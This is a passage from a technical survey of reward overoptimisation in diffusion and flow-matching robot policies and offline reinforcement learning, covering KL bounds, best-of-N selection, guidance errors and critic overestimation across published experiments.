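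Average scores by outcome therefore predict what weak optimisation does, while the highest scores determine what strong optimisation does. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a few rare, extremely high-scoring samples can reverse the direction of change. Their rarity makes a scorer hard to check in advance. The group that comes to dominate in the table accounts for one in 25 of the reference policy's rollouts, so a test of 50 rollouts would contain about two.

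### A limit on the damage

Staying close to the reference policy does come with a guarantee. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that the gain in mean score grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, provided that the scores under the reference policy have sub-Gaussian tails, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as in a bell curve. In the standard form of this bound,

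$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the scores. Any score confined between 0 and 1 meets the condition with $\sigma=\tfrac12$, and that includes a visual reward model's success probability.

The true success rate also lies between 0 and 1, so the same inequality applies to it. Whatever the proxy score rewards, the true success rate can't rise or fall by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The largest possible loss is 10 percentage points at a KL of 0.02 and 100 points at a KL of 2, which is no protection. The guarantee is therefore useful only when optimisation is too weak to improve the policy much.

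### Repeated rounds without an anchor

Reward-weighted fine-tuning comes closest to the shared target. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, proved that training a flow-matching model on data weighted by $w$ changes its learned distribution from $q$ to one proportional to $w\,q$, if the model fits the weighted data perfectly. With $w=e^{r/\beta}$, one round of this training gives exactly $\pi_\beta$.

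Online versions sample new data from the updated model and repeat the procedure. Each round then multiplies the distribution by the weight again, and after $n$ rounds

$$\pi_n(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\left(e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\right)^n=\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/(\beta/n)}$$

So $n$ rounds at $\beta$ equal one round at $\beta/n$. If the designer in the worked example chose a cautious $\beta=0.5$ and kept running rounds, rounds 1, 5, 10 and 25 would match the four optimised rows of the table. Success would peak at round 4 and fall to 1% by round 25. With no penalty tying the model to the original reference policy, optimisation gets stronger with every round, and $\beta$ only sets how quickly.

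Fan and colleagues show that as $n$ grows, the distribution collapses onto the single highest-scoring sample. To prevent this, they penalise the Wasserstein-2 distance from the original model, which measures how far samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They use this distance instead of KL divergence, which takes a lot of computation for flow-matching models.

If every success scores 1 and every failure scores 0, all successes tie for the top score. Repeated weighting then removes the failures and leaves the successful routes in the same proportions as in the reference policy. In theory, then, small differences between the learned scores of good rollouts cause mode collapse, but a correct yes-or-no reward doesn't. Real training also loses rare routes by chance. If a route appears in 2% of rollouts, a batch of 100 will contain no example of it about 13% of the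 time, and the next model will have nothing to learn it from.

Reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty aims for $\pi_\beta$, and Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO approximate it when they run close to convergence with a flexible enough network. PPO's clipping alone does not penalise distance from the reference policy, so, as with repeated weighting, nothing in the objective stops training before the policy reaches the top score, and in practice training stops when the budget runs out.

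The method of He and colleagues periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training. If each stage ran to convergence under a uniform penalty, every replacement would add another round of reweighting. Their method doesn't apply the penalty uniformly, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why replacing the reference policy both speeds up learning and weakens the protection against overoptimisation.

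GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has the effect of multiplying $\beta$ in the formula by that standard deviation. When a group's scores are nearly identical, the effective $\beta$ is therefore very small and the optimisation very strong.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of the scores. Let $U(\tau)$ be the fraction of the reference policy's rollouts that score no higher than $\tau$. Without ties, $U$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the best of $N$ draws has density $N u^{N-1}$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then

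$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although earlier work had treated it as exact in every case. They also showed that the gap can be large. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at best return the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the expression grows without limit as the designer draws more samples.

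The bound grows slowly, from 1.2 nats for $N=8$ to 3.2 nats for $N=64$, but best-of-N selection can still overoptimise. If the designer in the worked example could run $N$ complete rollouts in a simulator and keep the one with the highest score, success would peak at 57% for $N=9$, then fall to 50% for $N=16$ and 7% for $N=64$. The peak is slightly higher than the 50% that exponential reweighting reaches. Reweighting achieves the highest possible mean score at any given KL divergence, so it gives more weight to overrated rollouts than best-of-N does at the same divergence.

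Best-of-$N$ selection uses only the ranks of the scores, so it treats a wildly overrated rollout the same as one that barely comes top. Under exponential reweighting, a single very high score can outweigh all the others. Ignoring the size of the scores is therefore an advantage when a learned score has occasional large errors, but it doesn't help when the overrated behaviour is common enough to appear among the $N$ candidates.

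A physical robot cannot try $N$ complete attempts and keep the best, so it selects among candidate action chunks repeatedly during a single attempt. Beirami and colleagues prove that when selection repeats for each block of a sequence, the bound applies to each block and the total is the sum. Their setting is text generation, but the argument carries over to action chunks because the environment responds to a given chunk in the same way whichever policy chose it. A robot that picks the best of 8 chunks 40 times in an attempt could therefore move up to 48 nats from the reference policy. The actual distance may be far smaller, but a small $N$ per chunk does not guarantee weak optimisation over the whole attempt.

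Noise-space steering with a fixed set of noise sequences is easier to analyse. The ideal policy for Luo and colleagues' drawer selector gives each of its 24 sequences a probability proportional to $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is that sequence's mean score. If the selector starts from a uniform choice, its KL divergence from that start can't exceed $\log 24$, or about 3.2 nats. In the worked example, a divergence of that size was enough to make nearly every rollout a wrong-object failure.

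### Guidance learns the wrong average

Guidance has to adjust trajectories while they are still noisy and could become any of several different finished plans. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived the correct adjustment in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Let $p(\tau^0)$ be the diffusion planner's distribution over finished plans, and let $J(\tau^0)$ be a plan's return divided by $\beta$. The target is $\tilde p(\tau^0)=p(\tau^0)\,e^{J(\tau^0)}/Z$. Adding noise to samples from this target gives the distribution that the sampler should follow at noise level $k$:

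$$\tilde p(\tau^k)=\int q(\tau^k\mid\tau^0)\,\frac{p(\tau^0)\,e^{J(\tau^0)}}{Z}\,d\tau^0=\frac{p(\tau^k)}{Z}\;\mathbb E\left[e^{J(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^k\right]$$

The second step is Bayes' rule: $q(\tau^k\mid\tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)$ equals $p(\tau^k)$ times the probability of the finished plan given the noisy one. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

$$\nabla\log\tilde p(\tau^k)=\nabla\log p(\tau^k)+\nabla\log\mathbb E\left[e^{J(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^k\right]$$

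The denoiser already supplies the first term. The second is the exact guidance. (Lee and Choi repeat this derivation but print a minus sign between the two terms. Lu and colleagues subtract because they write the formula for an energy, which is the negative of the return. For a return, the guidance must be added.)

Diffuser, the planner of Janner and colleagues, instead trains its return predictor by squared error. The best possible predictor under squared error is the plain average, $\mathbb E[J\mid\tau^k]$. By Jensen's inequality this is never larger than the correct quantity, and for small variations in $J$ the difference is mostly a matter of variance:

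$$\log\mathbb E\left[e^{J}\mid\tau^k\right]=\mathbb E[J\mid\tau^k]+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(J\mid\tau^k)+\dots$$

Suppose one noisy plan is equally likely to become a finished plan with $J=0$ or $J=4$, and another will certainly reach $J=2.5$. The squared-error predictor gives them values of 2 and 2.5, which steers the sampler towards the second. The exact values are about 3.3 and 2.5, so the sampler should steer towards the first, which can lead to the best finished plan.

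This error grows with the strength of guidance. Because $J$ is the return divided by $\beta$, the average grows in proportion to $1/\beta$ and the missing variance term in proportion to $1/\beta^2$. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of the methods on two-dimensional toy distributions, exact guidance had its clearest advantage when the tilt was strong. Raising the guidance scale $\omega$ after training adds another error, because $\omega\log\mathbb E[e^J]$ generally differs from $\log\mathbb E[e^{\omega J}]$. Both errors disappear at the end of sampling, when only one finished plan is still possible.

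Some methods avoid training a predictor for noisy plans by scoring the denoiser's current estimate of the finished plan. Lu and colleagues show that this is also inexact. The estimate is an average over possible plans, and the average of a route to the left of an obstacle and a route to the right may run straight through it. A learned score is then applied to a plan unlike anything in its training data.

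Their own solution takes a group of plans with known scores, adds noise to them, and trains the guidance network to predict the plans' relative weights $e^{J}$ from the noisy versions alone. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the gradient of the network's output is exactly the right guidance. But it is exact only for the score it is given, so in the worked example, exact guidance at $\beta=0.02$ would produce wrong-object failures 99% of the time.

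Squared-error guidance is therefore a separate problem from a faulty score, and its main effect isn't obviously reward hacking. In the small example above, it produces plans with lower returns than the target would give. The more serious concern is that errors in the guidance push the sample to noisy trajectories unlike those the denoiser and return predictor were trained on, where neither is reliable.

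Lee and Choi try to show that the error becomes large for long plans. They define the guidance gap as the length of the difference between the exact and the squared-error gradient. If a trajectory consists of $d$ numbers, they state that there is some $\tau^k$ for which

$$\left\|\nabla\log\mathbb E\left[e^{J}\mid\tau^k\right]-\nabla\,\mathbb E\left[J\mid\tau^k\right]\right\|\;\ge\;\frac{c\,\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}$$

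where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$. Their proof rewrites the gap as the length of $\mathbb E[\delta\,\varepsilon]/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the trajectory, and $\delta=e^J/\mathbb E[e^J]-J$ is the difference between the weights that the two kinds of guidance give to a finished plan. In high dimensions $\varepsilon$ has length close to $\sqrt d$. The proof then picks a $\tau^k$ at which $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ line up.

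Even taken at face value, this result shows only that one bad point exists. It doesn't show that the points a planner typically visits are bad, or that the sampler ever reaches the bad one. The proof also has weak steps. It treats the finished plans compatible with a noisy one as a simple Gaussian distribution, although real trajectories are far more structured, and it relies on $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ being aligned without demonstrating it.

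The alignment is a substantial assumption. The components of $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so the length of $\mathbb E[\delta\,\varepsilon]$ can't exceed the root mean square of $\delta$. The gap can grow like $\sqrt d$ only if $\delta$ also grows with the dimension. That may well happen when longer plans have more variable returns, but the proposition assumes only that the return is non-constant, which doesn't guarantee it. The case for Lee and Choi's remedy, which projects guided samples back towards recorded trajectories, has to rest on their experiments.

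### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

If the reference policy gives a rollout zero probability, the reweighted policy $\pi_\beta$ does too, at every $\beta$. The worked example could follow the policy to collapse only because the reference policy gave all four groups of rollouts nonzero probability.

Fine-tuning changes a network whose weights are shared across all situations, so making one action chunk more likely in one scene also alters what the policy does in others. The result can be a movement that the reference policy never made. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first-order description of full-denoiser training, although the direction of its predictions was mostly correct in their robot studies.

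Methods differ in how easily they produce behaviour outside the reference policy's range. Selecting among complete rollouts cannot do so, but selecting among action chunks can, because a series of individually ordinary chunks may take the robot somewhere no demonstration reached. Guidance can go further outside that range, because its gradient points towards a higher predicted score whether or not any real trajectory lies in that direction.

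People often use reinforcement learning because it can find new behaviour that is better than anything in the demonstrations. But testing a learned score on the reference policy's rollouts can't show how it will rate that new behaviour. The theory doesn't predict how often optimisation will find new behaviour that is overrated, or how large the errors in its score will be.

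## Offline experiments with guidance at sampling time

A clear test for overoptimisation under guidance would raise the guidance scale $\omega$ in steps and plot both the return the score predicts for each plan and the return the agent actually gets against it. None of the experiments below reports both curves. Most report achieved return at a single tuned scale, and some count physically impossible plans. These plans fall outside the data distribution, but they are only indirect evidence of overoptimisation, because a planner can also produce them without guidance from a score.

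Most of this work builds on Diffuser, the planner that Janner and colleagues steer with the gradient of a learned return predictor. The usual tests come from D4RL, a public collection of simulated tasks with fixed datasets. Bodies run or hop in the locomotion tasks, a point moves through a maze in Maze2D, and a four-legged robot walks through one in AntMaze. A D4RL score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 roughly matches an expert, though scores can exceed 100.

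Guidance at a well-chosen scale seems to help. In the results Lee and Choi collected for nine locomotion datasets, plain imitation averages 51.9 and Diffuser averages 77.5. The largest gap is on a hopping dataset of mixed quality, where imitation scores 18.1 and Diffuser scores 93.6. A return predictor that was badly wrong near the data would be very unlikely to produce such a gap.

These scores don't show how stronger guidance would perform. For their own planner, Lee and Choi picked $\omega$ from six values between 0.0001 and 0.3 in locomotion and between 0.001 and 5 in AntMaze, and reported only the achieved return at the chosen value. If they chose it by achieved return, as is usual, they used the true outcome to prevent excessive optimisation. A designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't do this, because they couldn't measure achieved return.

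### Plans that pass through walls

Lee and Choi measured impossible plans directly in Maze2D. They drew random pairs of start and goal positions, generated several plans for each pair, and used a program that knows the maze to check for plans that cross a wall. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its plans did so. These are the results for the large maze:

| Method | 10 plans per pair | 20 plans | 30 plans |
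|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 50% | 62% | 66% |
| Diffuser with a gradient that penalises walls | 49% | 54% | 61% |
| Diffuser with projection | 35% | 35% | 38% |

The proportion of individual plans that cross a wall must be much lower than 66%, since one bad plan in 30 is enough to count as a failure. Some pairs of positions are also evidently much harder than others. If every plan had the same chance of crossing a wall, a 50% failure rate with 10 plans would imply about 88% with 30, rather than the observed 66%.

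In this test, Diffuser received only a start and a goal, with no return gradient, so its wall crossings came from ordinary sampling errors rather than from optimising a score. A study that counts impossible plans under guidance also needs to count them without guidance for comparison.

Lee and Choi also used a gradient to guide sampling towards rarely visited parts of the maze, which found new routes but tended to add infeasible ones. Even a gradient that directly penalised walls helped only a little, as the table shows. They suggest that gradients handle irregularly shaped obstacles poorly.

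### Projecting plans back towards the data

Lee and Choi's remedy, LoMAP, needs no further training. It adds a correction after a guided denoising step:

1. The denoiser estimates the finished plan from the current noisy one.
2. The program finds the 5, 10 or 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
3. It adds noise to these neighbours until they match the current noise level.
4. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which the noisy neighbours vary, keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance.
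5. The program projects the noisy plan onto those directions and discards the rest.

The last step replaces $\tau^{k-1}$ with $UU^\top\tau^{k-1}$, where the columns of the matrix $U$ are the directions kept. This is a severe restriction, because a plan for the hopping robot has 448 numbers (32 time steps of 14 numbers each) and the projection leaves at most 20 independent directions. Lee and Choi found that projecting only in the middle and later denoising steps saves computation and can improve the results.

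The projection raised the average score in every group of tasks:

| Tasks | Planner | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Diffuser | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Maze2D, fixed goal | Diffuser | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Maze2D, random goal | Diffuser | 129.4 | 138.9 |
| AntMaze | Diffuser | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| AntMaze | Hierarchical Diffuser | 55.3 | 86.7 |

Hierarchical Diffuser plans a series of widely spaced subgoals, then uses a second diffusion model to plan the movements between them. Without projection, the subgoals often led through walls, so the second model could not plan valid movements between them.

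The locomotion comparison is less controlled than the others. Lee and Choi copied Diffuser's scores from the original paper but tuned the guidance scale and the number of neighbours for their own version, so some of the 5.3-point gain may come from the tuning.

They also checked whether locomotion plans obey the simulator's physics. For each planned state and action, they measured the squared distance between the next state in the plan and the one the simulator would produce. Projection lowered this error on all nine datasets, but larger reductions didn't always come with larger gains in score. On the medium-quality walking dataset, the error fell by about a quarter and the score rose by only 0.3 points, whereas on the medium-quality hopping dataset, the error fell by about an eighth and the score rose by 19.4. Greater physical realism is therefore not a reliable sign of better outcomes,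 and physically impossible plans are probably not a reliable sign of overoptimisation.

Lee and Choi acknowledge that the projection, by keeping plans close to recorded trajectories, may prevent the planner from finding new behaviour, including behaviour better than anything in the data. These benchmarks barely test for this limitation.

### Requesting a return instead of climbing towards one

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, proposed Decision Diffuser, a planner with no learned value function. It trains on trajectories labelled with their recorded returns, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. At test time, classifier-free guidance steers sampling towards a return of 1, with a guidance scale on which 1 means ordinary conditioning on that return. The sampler also adds less random noise than usual at each step, which favours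 the most likely plans. The diffusion model generates only states, and a separate network, called an inverse dynamics model, predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one.

Ajay and colleagues make two claims for this design. The first is that it avoids the errors of Q-functions, which are trained partly on their own estimates and can become unstable, especially on actions missing from the data. This is true almost by definition, since the return labels come from recorded data and no separate model scores the plans.

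They also claim, much less convincingly, that the planner runs no risk of distribution shift because it learns by fitting the data. The designer can still ask a model trained this way for something the data never contained. For example, an agent that has already wasted half an episode may be in a state from which no recorded trajectory achieved a return of 1. The data then contain the state and the requested return separately but not together.

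Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* that always requesting a return of 1 could produce unrealistic or unstable plans. They point out that the return still available changes during an episode while the request stays fixed. They therefore tuned the requested return between 0.5 and 1.5 for each task, along with a guidance scale between 1 and 6. A request of 1.5 is well above the return of the best trajectory in the data.

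Their results give achieved return only at the best setting, so they don't show where return peaks or how fast it falls. For this kind of planner, the most informative plot would show achieved return against requested return. If achieved return fell as the request rose past 1, that would be the equivalent of overoptimisation, even though the planner has no learned score.

### Guidance compared with selection

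The same study, which covered more than 6,000 trained models, compared four ways of choosing a plan. A planner can take a single unguided sample, follow the gradient of a return predictor, use classifier-free guidance, or draw a set of unguided plans (50 by default) and keep the one with the highest predicted return. The Kitchen tasks simulate manipulation with a robot arm, and the Adroit tasks with a robot hand. For the first three groups of tasks, each entry is the method's best average among the planning strides tested, where the stride is the number of time steps between planned states.

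| How the planner chooses | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided plan | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Gradient of a return predictor | 127.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 93.5 | 57.1 | **88.6** | 67.7 |
| Best of several unguided plans | **163.6** | **83.2** | 83.8 | **69.5** |

Removing the learned scorer did not make guidance reliable. Classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use one, did worse than no guidance in AntMaze even after tuning. Excessive guidance probably doesn't fully explain this, because the range of scales included ordinary conditioning.

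Selection did best in three of the four groups, although it depends on a learned return predictor, which Ajay and colleagues wanted to avoid. How the planner uses the predictor evidently matters. Unlike gradient guidance, selection chooses only among plans the planner already produces. It also scores finished plans, which avoids the averaging error of squared-error guidance. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributed.

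Kitchen is the exception. Most of its recorded trajectories are mediocre, and Lu, Han and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the dataset contains many near-optimal examples. When it has few, good plans are rare among the candidates.

Selection can fail too. With a stride of five time steps, choosing the best of several plans gave lower returns than taking one unguided plan on three of the four AntMaze datasets:

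| AntMaze dataset | One unguided plan | Highest predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, "diverse" | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Large maze, "play" | 30.8 | 18.2 |
| Medium maze, "diverse" | 57.0 | 24.2 |
| Medium maze, "play" | 60.8 | 73.2 |

At every decision, the method selects the candidate plan with the highest predicted return. Selecting plans this way lowered achieved return, which is what overoptimisation means. The predictor must have tended to predict higher returns for worse plans, because selecting with an uninformative predictor would have been equivalent to picking plans at random, and the scores would have stayed about the same.

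Lu, Han and colleagues don't discuss this result, so its cause is uncertain. Their training return subtracts a point for every time step, so the predictor may have given higher scores to plans that reach the goal implausibly fast. At strides of 15 and 25, selection beat the single unguided plan on all four datasets. The failure could therefore come from one badly trained predictor, and the small standard errors over 500 episodes don't rule that out.

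### How strong guidance can get before success falls

Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, found that the best guidance strength varies between tasks even within one maze. In their tasks, an agent has to pick up a piece of gold that lies off the shortest route on the way to its goal. The further the gold is from the route the planner would otherwise take, the more the best strength changes, so no single setting works for every task.

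The gold task also shows how a proxy score can be wrong without any learned error. An agent succeeds if it touches the gold once, so what matters is the smallest distance between the plan and the gold. For the gradient, however, the planner uses the sum of the distances at all time steps:

$$J_{\text{gradient}}=-\sum_t\|s_t-s_{\text{gold}}\|,\qquad J_{\text{true}}=-\min_t\|s_t-s_{\text{gold}}\|$$

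A four-step plan that touches the gold and then moves on, with distances of 0, 6, 6 and 6, would score −18 when the negative distances are summed. A plan that stays nearby without ever touching the gold, with distances of 2, 2, 2 and 2, would score better, at −8, even though it fails the task.

Diffuser with gradient guidance scored 4.3 on this task in the large maze. Drawing several plans and choosing among them by the true distance raised the score to 25.0. Jeon and colleagues' method reached 47.6. It generates a varied set of plans, partly noises them again from a random point onwards, and applies guidance while denoising them a second time, so that the search starts near realistic plans. Diffuser's low score isn't necessarily due to reward hacking. Guidance too weak to pull the plan off the shortest route would also have missed the gold, and the results don't include both distance scores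 at different guidance strengths.

Robot policies face a similar conflict between following a user's wishes and moving coherently. Wang and colleagues' inference-time policy steering lets a person choose a point in space and pulls the robot's motion towards it. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) reports that Wang and colleagues found that a stronger pull makes movements less smooth and sometimes incoherent. Du and Song explain that the gradient can push the noisy actions outside the range the denoiser was trained on, and that the resulting errors compound over the remaining steps.

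Wang and colleagues' remedy, stochastic sampling, repeats each denoising step several times before moving to the next noise level, which stabilises the effect of the guidance. Lee and Choi adapted it for their maze test, where it reduced the proportion of start and goal pairs with a wall-crossing plan from 66% to 47% at 30 plans per pair, while projection reached 38%.

DynaGuide itself steers an ordinary diffusion policy that outputs chunks of 16 actions. A user supplies pictures $g^+$ of outcomes they want and, optionally, pictures $g^-$ of outcomes they don't want. A separate dynamics model $h$ predicts what the scene will look like after an action chunk $A$, using image features $\phi$ from a pretrained vision network. The score rewards predicted outcomes that resemble the wanted pictures:

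$$d=\log\sum_i\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(g_i^+)-h(\phi(O),A)\|}{\sigma}\right)-\log\sum_j\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(g_j^-)-h(\phi(O),A)\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

The parameter $\sigma$ controls how much the nearest picture dominates. At each denoising step, the gradient of $d$ changes the action chunk.

Du and Song tested this on a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and loose cubes, and measured success from simulator state. On the fixed parts of the desk, the robot performed the requested behaviour in 70% of attempts on average, 8.7 times the unguided rate. They also steered a publicly available policy on a real robot arm, which chose the cup of the requested colour in 72.5% of attempts, and in 80% when that cup was hidden behind another.

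Their sweep of the guidance scale comes closest to the test described at the start of this section. In turning on the switch, the policy had low success under weak guidance. Success rose as the scale increased, then fell when strong guidance made the policy unstable. The best values were usually between 1.2 and 1.8, with each denoising step repeated four times. More repetitions generally improved success.

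The plot of this sweep shows the true outcome but not $d$. If $d$ kept rising while success fell, the policy was exploiting errors in the dynamics model or the image features, which is overoptimisation. If $d$ fell too, the guidance had broken the sampler. Du and Song's reference to instability makes the second explanation plausible. Recording $d$ for the same attempts, preferably computed from both the predicted and final scenes, would help to decide between them.

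Another experiment by Du and Song shows that steering depends heavily on how reliable the score is on noisy inputs. The dynamics model normally trains on a mixture of clean and noisy actions. When they trained it on clean actions only, steering became much less effective. For most of the denoising process, the score was then computed from action chunks unlike any the model had trained on.

Du and Song also compared guidance with selection using the same score, and guidance did better, with a clear advantage on the small movable cubes. When they removed 99% of the switch examples from the policy's training data, guidance still beat selection and succeeded 40% of the time. Their version of selection drew only five candidates, which may explain why these results differ from those on AntMaze and Maze2D. A behaviour that appears in 1% of samples has about a 5% chance of being among five candidates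 and a 39% chance of being among 50. Guidance is most useful for behaviour that the unguided policy rarely produces, but the designer also has the least data for checking the score in those cases.

### Safe plans that the robot cannot follow

Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, report both a score computed from the plan and the result of executing it. They placed a circular forbidden zone near a narrow corner of the large Maze2D maze and ran 100 simulated episodes with random starts and goals. The score is the safety margin, the smallest distance between the planned path and the zone. It is negative if the path enters the zone. The true outcome is whether the agent reaches its goal without hitting a wall or entering the zone.

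One of the planners they tested, SafeDiffuser, corrects Diffuser's plan during denoising to keep it out of the zone.

| Result | Diffuser | SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin of the plan | −0.924 | 0.010 |
| Successful episodes | 52% | 36% |
| Episodes ending in a wall collision | 26% | 40% |
| Episodes ending in the forbidden zone | 21% | 23% |

The plans became safe according to the score, but the agent entered the forbidden zone about as often as before and hit walls more often. The agent evidently could not follow the corrected plans, so the score included planned states that the agent never reached.

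The proxy score rose while the true outcome fell, as in overoptimisation, but the score here is a hand-written formula that places the forbidden zone correctly. The error comes from applying that formula to an imaginary trajectory. The experiment also compares only results with and without the correction, so it doesn't show how the damage grows with the correction's strength. Ordinary gradient guidance towards safety barely changed the results, with a margin of −0.922 and a success rate of 52%.

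Yang and colleagues give a condition under which a correction drives a plan away from the data. Let $D$ be the plan's current distance from the set of realistic trajectories, $f_\perp$ the part of the correction that points directly away from that set, and $C$ the largest possible pull of the denoiser. For small enough denoising steps, the expected squared distance increases if

$$D\left(\|f_\perp\|-C\right)-\tfrac12 R>0$$

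where $R$ bounds the effect of random noise and the curvature of the set. The outward push must exceed the strongest pull the denoiser can exert, by a margin that depends on $R$. Nothing in the proof requires the push to come from a safety rule, so the same condition applies to the gradient of a learned return. It is sufficient but not necessary, and a plan may drift away under weaker guidance.

Their own planner builds a graph of states from the recorded data, deletes the unsafe ones, and finds a route through the rest. It uses diffusion only for the short segments between states on that route, and it makes no corrections during denoising. It succeeded in 98% of episodes with a margin of 0.770, so the task was feasible and SafeDiffuser's failures came from how it imposed the constraint.

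Correction lowered the task score much less in locomotion, where the safety rule limits how high the robot may rise. For the walking robot, SafeDiffuser raised the margin from −7.405 to 0 and scored 0.332 against Diffuser's 0.349, a difference well within the variation between episodes. For the hopping robot, SafeDiffuser scored 0.442 and Diffuser 0.444. Both robots made a new plan from the latest observation after every action, so a bad plan could affect only one action.

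## Offline experiments with policies trained or selected by a learned critic

In the guidance experiments, the score and the model it steered were both fixed in advance. Most offline reinforcement learning with diffusion policies instead trains the policy and the critic at the same time on the same fixed dataset, so errors in one affect the other. The true outcome in these experiments is the return the agent achieves in the simulator, usually reported as a D4RL score.

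### How the critic comes to overrate actions

A critic $Q_\phi(s,a)$ trains on recorded transitions, each made up of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It learns to match the reward plus the discounted value of the action the current policy $\pi$ would take next:

$$\mathcal L(\phi_i)=\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D,\;a'\sim\pi}\left[\left(r+\gamma\min_{j=1,2}Q_{\phi'_j}(s',a')-Q_{\phi_i}(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

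Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the primes mark slowly updated copies of two critics. Taking the lower of their predictions is a standard precaution against overestimation.

The action $a$ comes from the dataset, but $a'$ comes from the policy. This lets an error grow:

1. The policy generates an action $a'$ that the dataset doesn't contain for state $s'$. No recorded outcome constrains the critic there, so its value may be far too high.
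2. That value enters the training target for the recorded action $a$ that led to $s'$, and the critic starts to overrate $a$ as well.
3. The policy update makes highly valued actions more likely, including $a'$.
4. The next targets contain $a'$ more often, and the error spreads to earlier states.

*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same overestimation loop. Underestimates do less harm, because the policy avoids actions the critic underrates, so those values rarely enter the critic's training targets.

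A simple calculation shows how large the effect can get. Suppose that at every step the critic overrates the policy's action by $\delta$ more than it overrates recorded actions. The overestimate $b$ of recorded actions then settles where

$$b=\gamma(b+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, an error of 0.1 per step grows to 9.9.

Optimisation finds actions that a learned critic overrates, just as it finds pictures that an image scorer overrates. An image scorer usually stays fixed while the generator trains, so its error on a given picture doesn't change, but this kind of critic changes with the policy and can come to overrate even recorded actions. The critic does have an advantage over an image scorer, because the recorded rewards in these benchmarks are correct and a perfectly accurate critic would leave nothing to exploit.

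### Adding a critic term to the imitation loss

Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Diffusion Q-learning. The policy generates one action at a time, using five denoising steps on D4RL, and minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(s,a^k,k)\|^2\right]-\frac{\eta}{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}|Q_\phi(s,a)|}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a^0\sim\pi_\theta}\left[Q_\phi(s,a^0)\right]$$

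The first term is the ordinary imitation loss. The second favours actions with a high critic value, and its gradient passes back through every denoising step, as in direct backpropagation for image models. Dividing by the critic's average magnitude makes the weight $\eta$ comparable between datasets.

The imitation term constrains the policy less than the KL penalty in the shared target does. It averages over recorded actions, so it mainly penalises a policy for failing to reproduce them. If a policy moves 10% of its probability to off-data actions and keeps the rest in proportion, its average log-likelihood on the recorded actions falls by only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.1 nats. But its KL divergence from the reference policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, would be very large, because the reference policy almost never produces the off-data actions.

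The critic term helped on the three medium-expert locomotion datasets, which mix mediocre and expert behaviour. Imitation alone averaged 85.9, and Diffusion Q-learning averaged 106.9.

The critic term lowered performance when Wang and colleagues combined it with a weaker generator, a conditional variational autoencoder. On the medium-expert walking dataset, the autoencoder scored 102.5 by imitation alone and 50.5 with the critic term, with large differences between runs. The same kind of autoencoder scored 110.7 under BCQ, an older method that strictly limits how far actions can move from the imitated ones. The diffusion policy scored 111.2 with no such limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the autoencoder's poor imitation of the data, which would have left the policy freer to choose bad actions that the critic rated highly.

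*Compositional Average Velocity Modeling for Efficient Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Syarubany and colleagues, 2026) includes one experiment with almost no imitation. Its flow-matching policy, InsQL, generates an action in a single step and adds the same critic term to its imitation loss. One part of the imitation loss ties the network's predictions over very short intervals to the data, and the other makes its predictions over long intervals agree with those over shorter ones.

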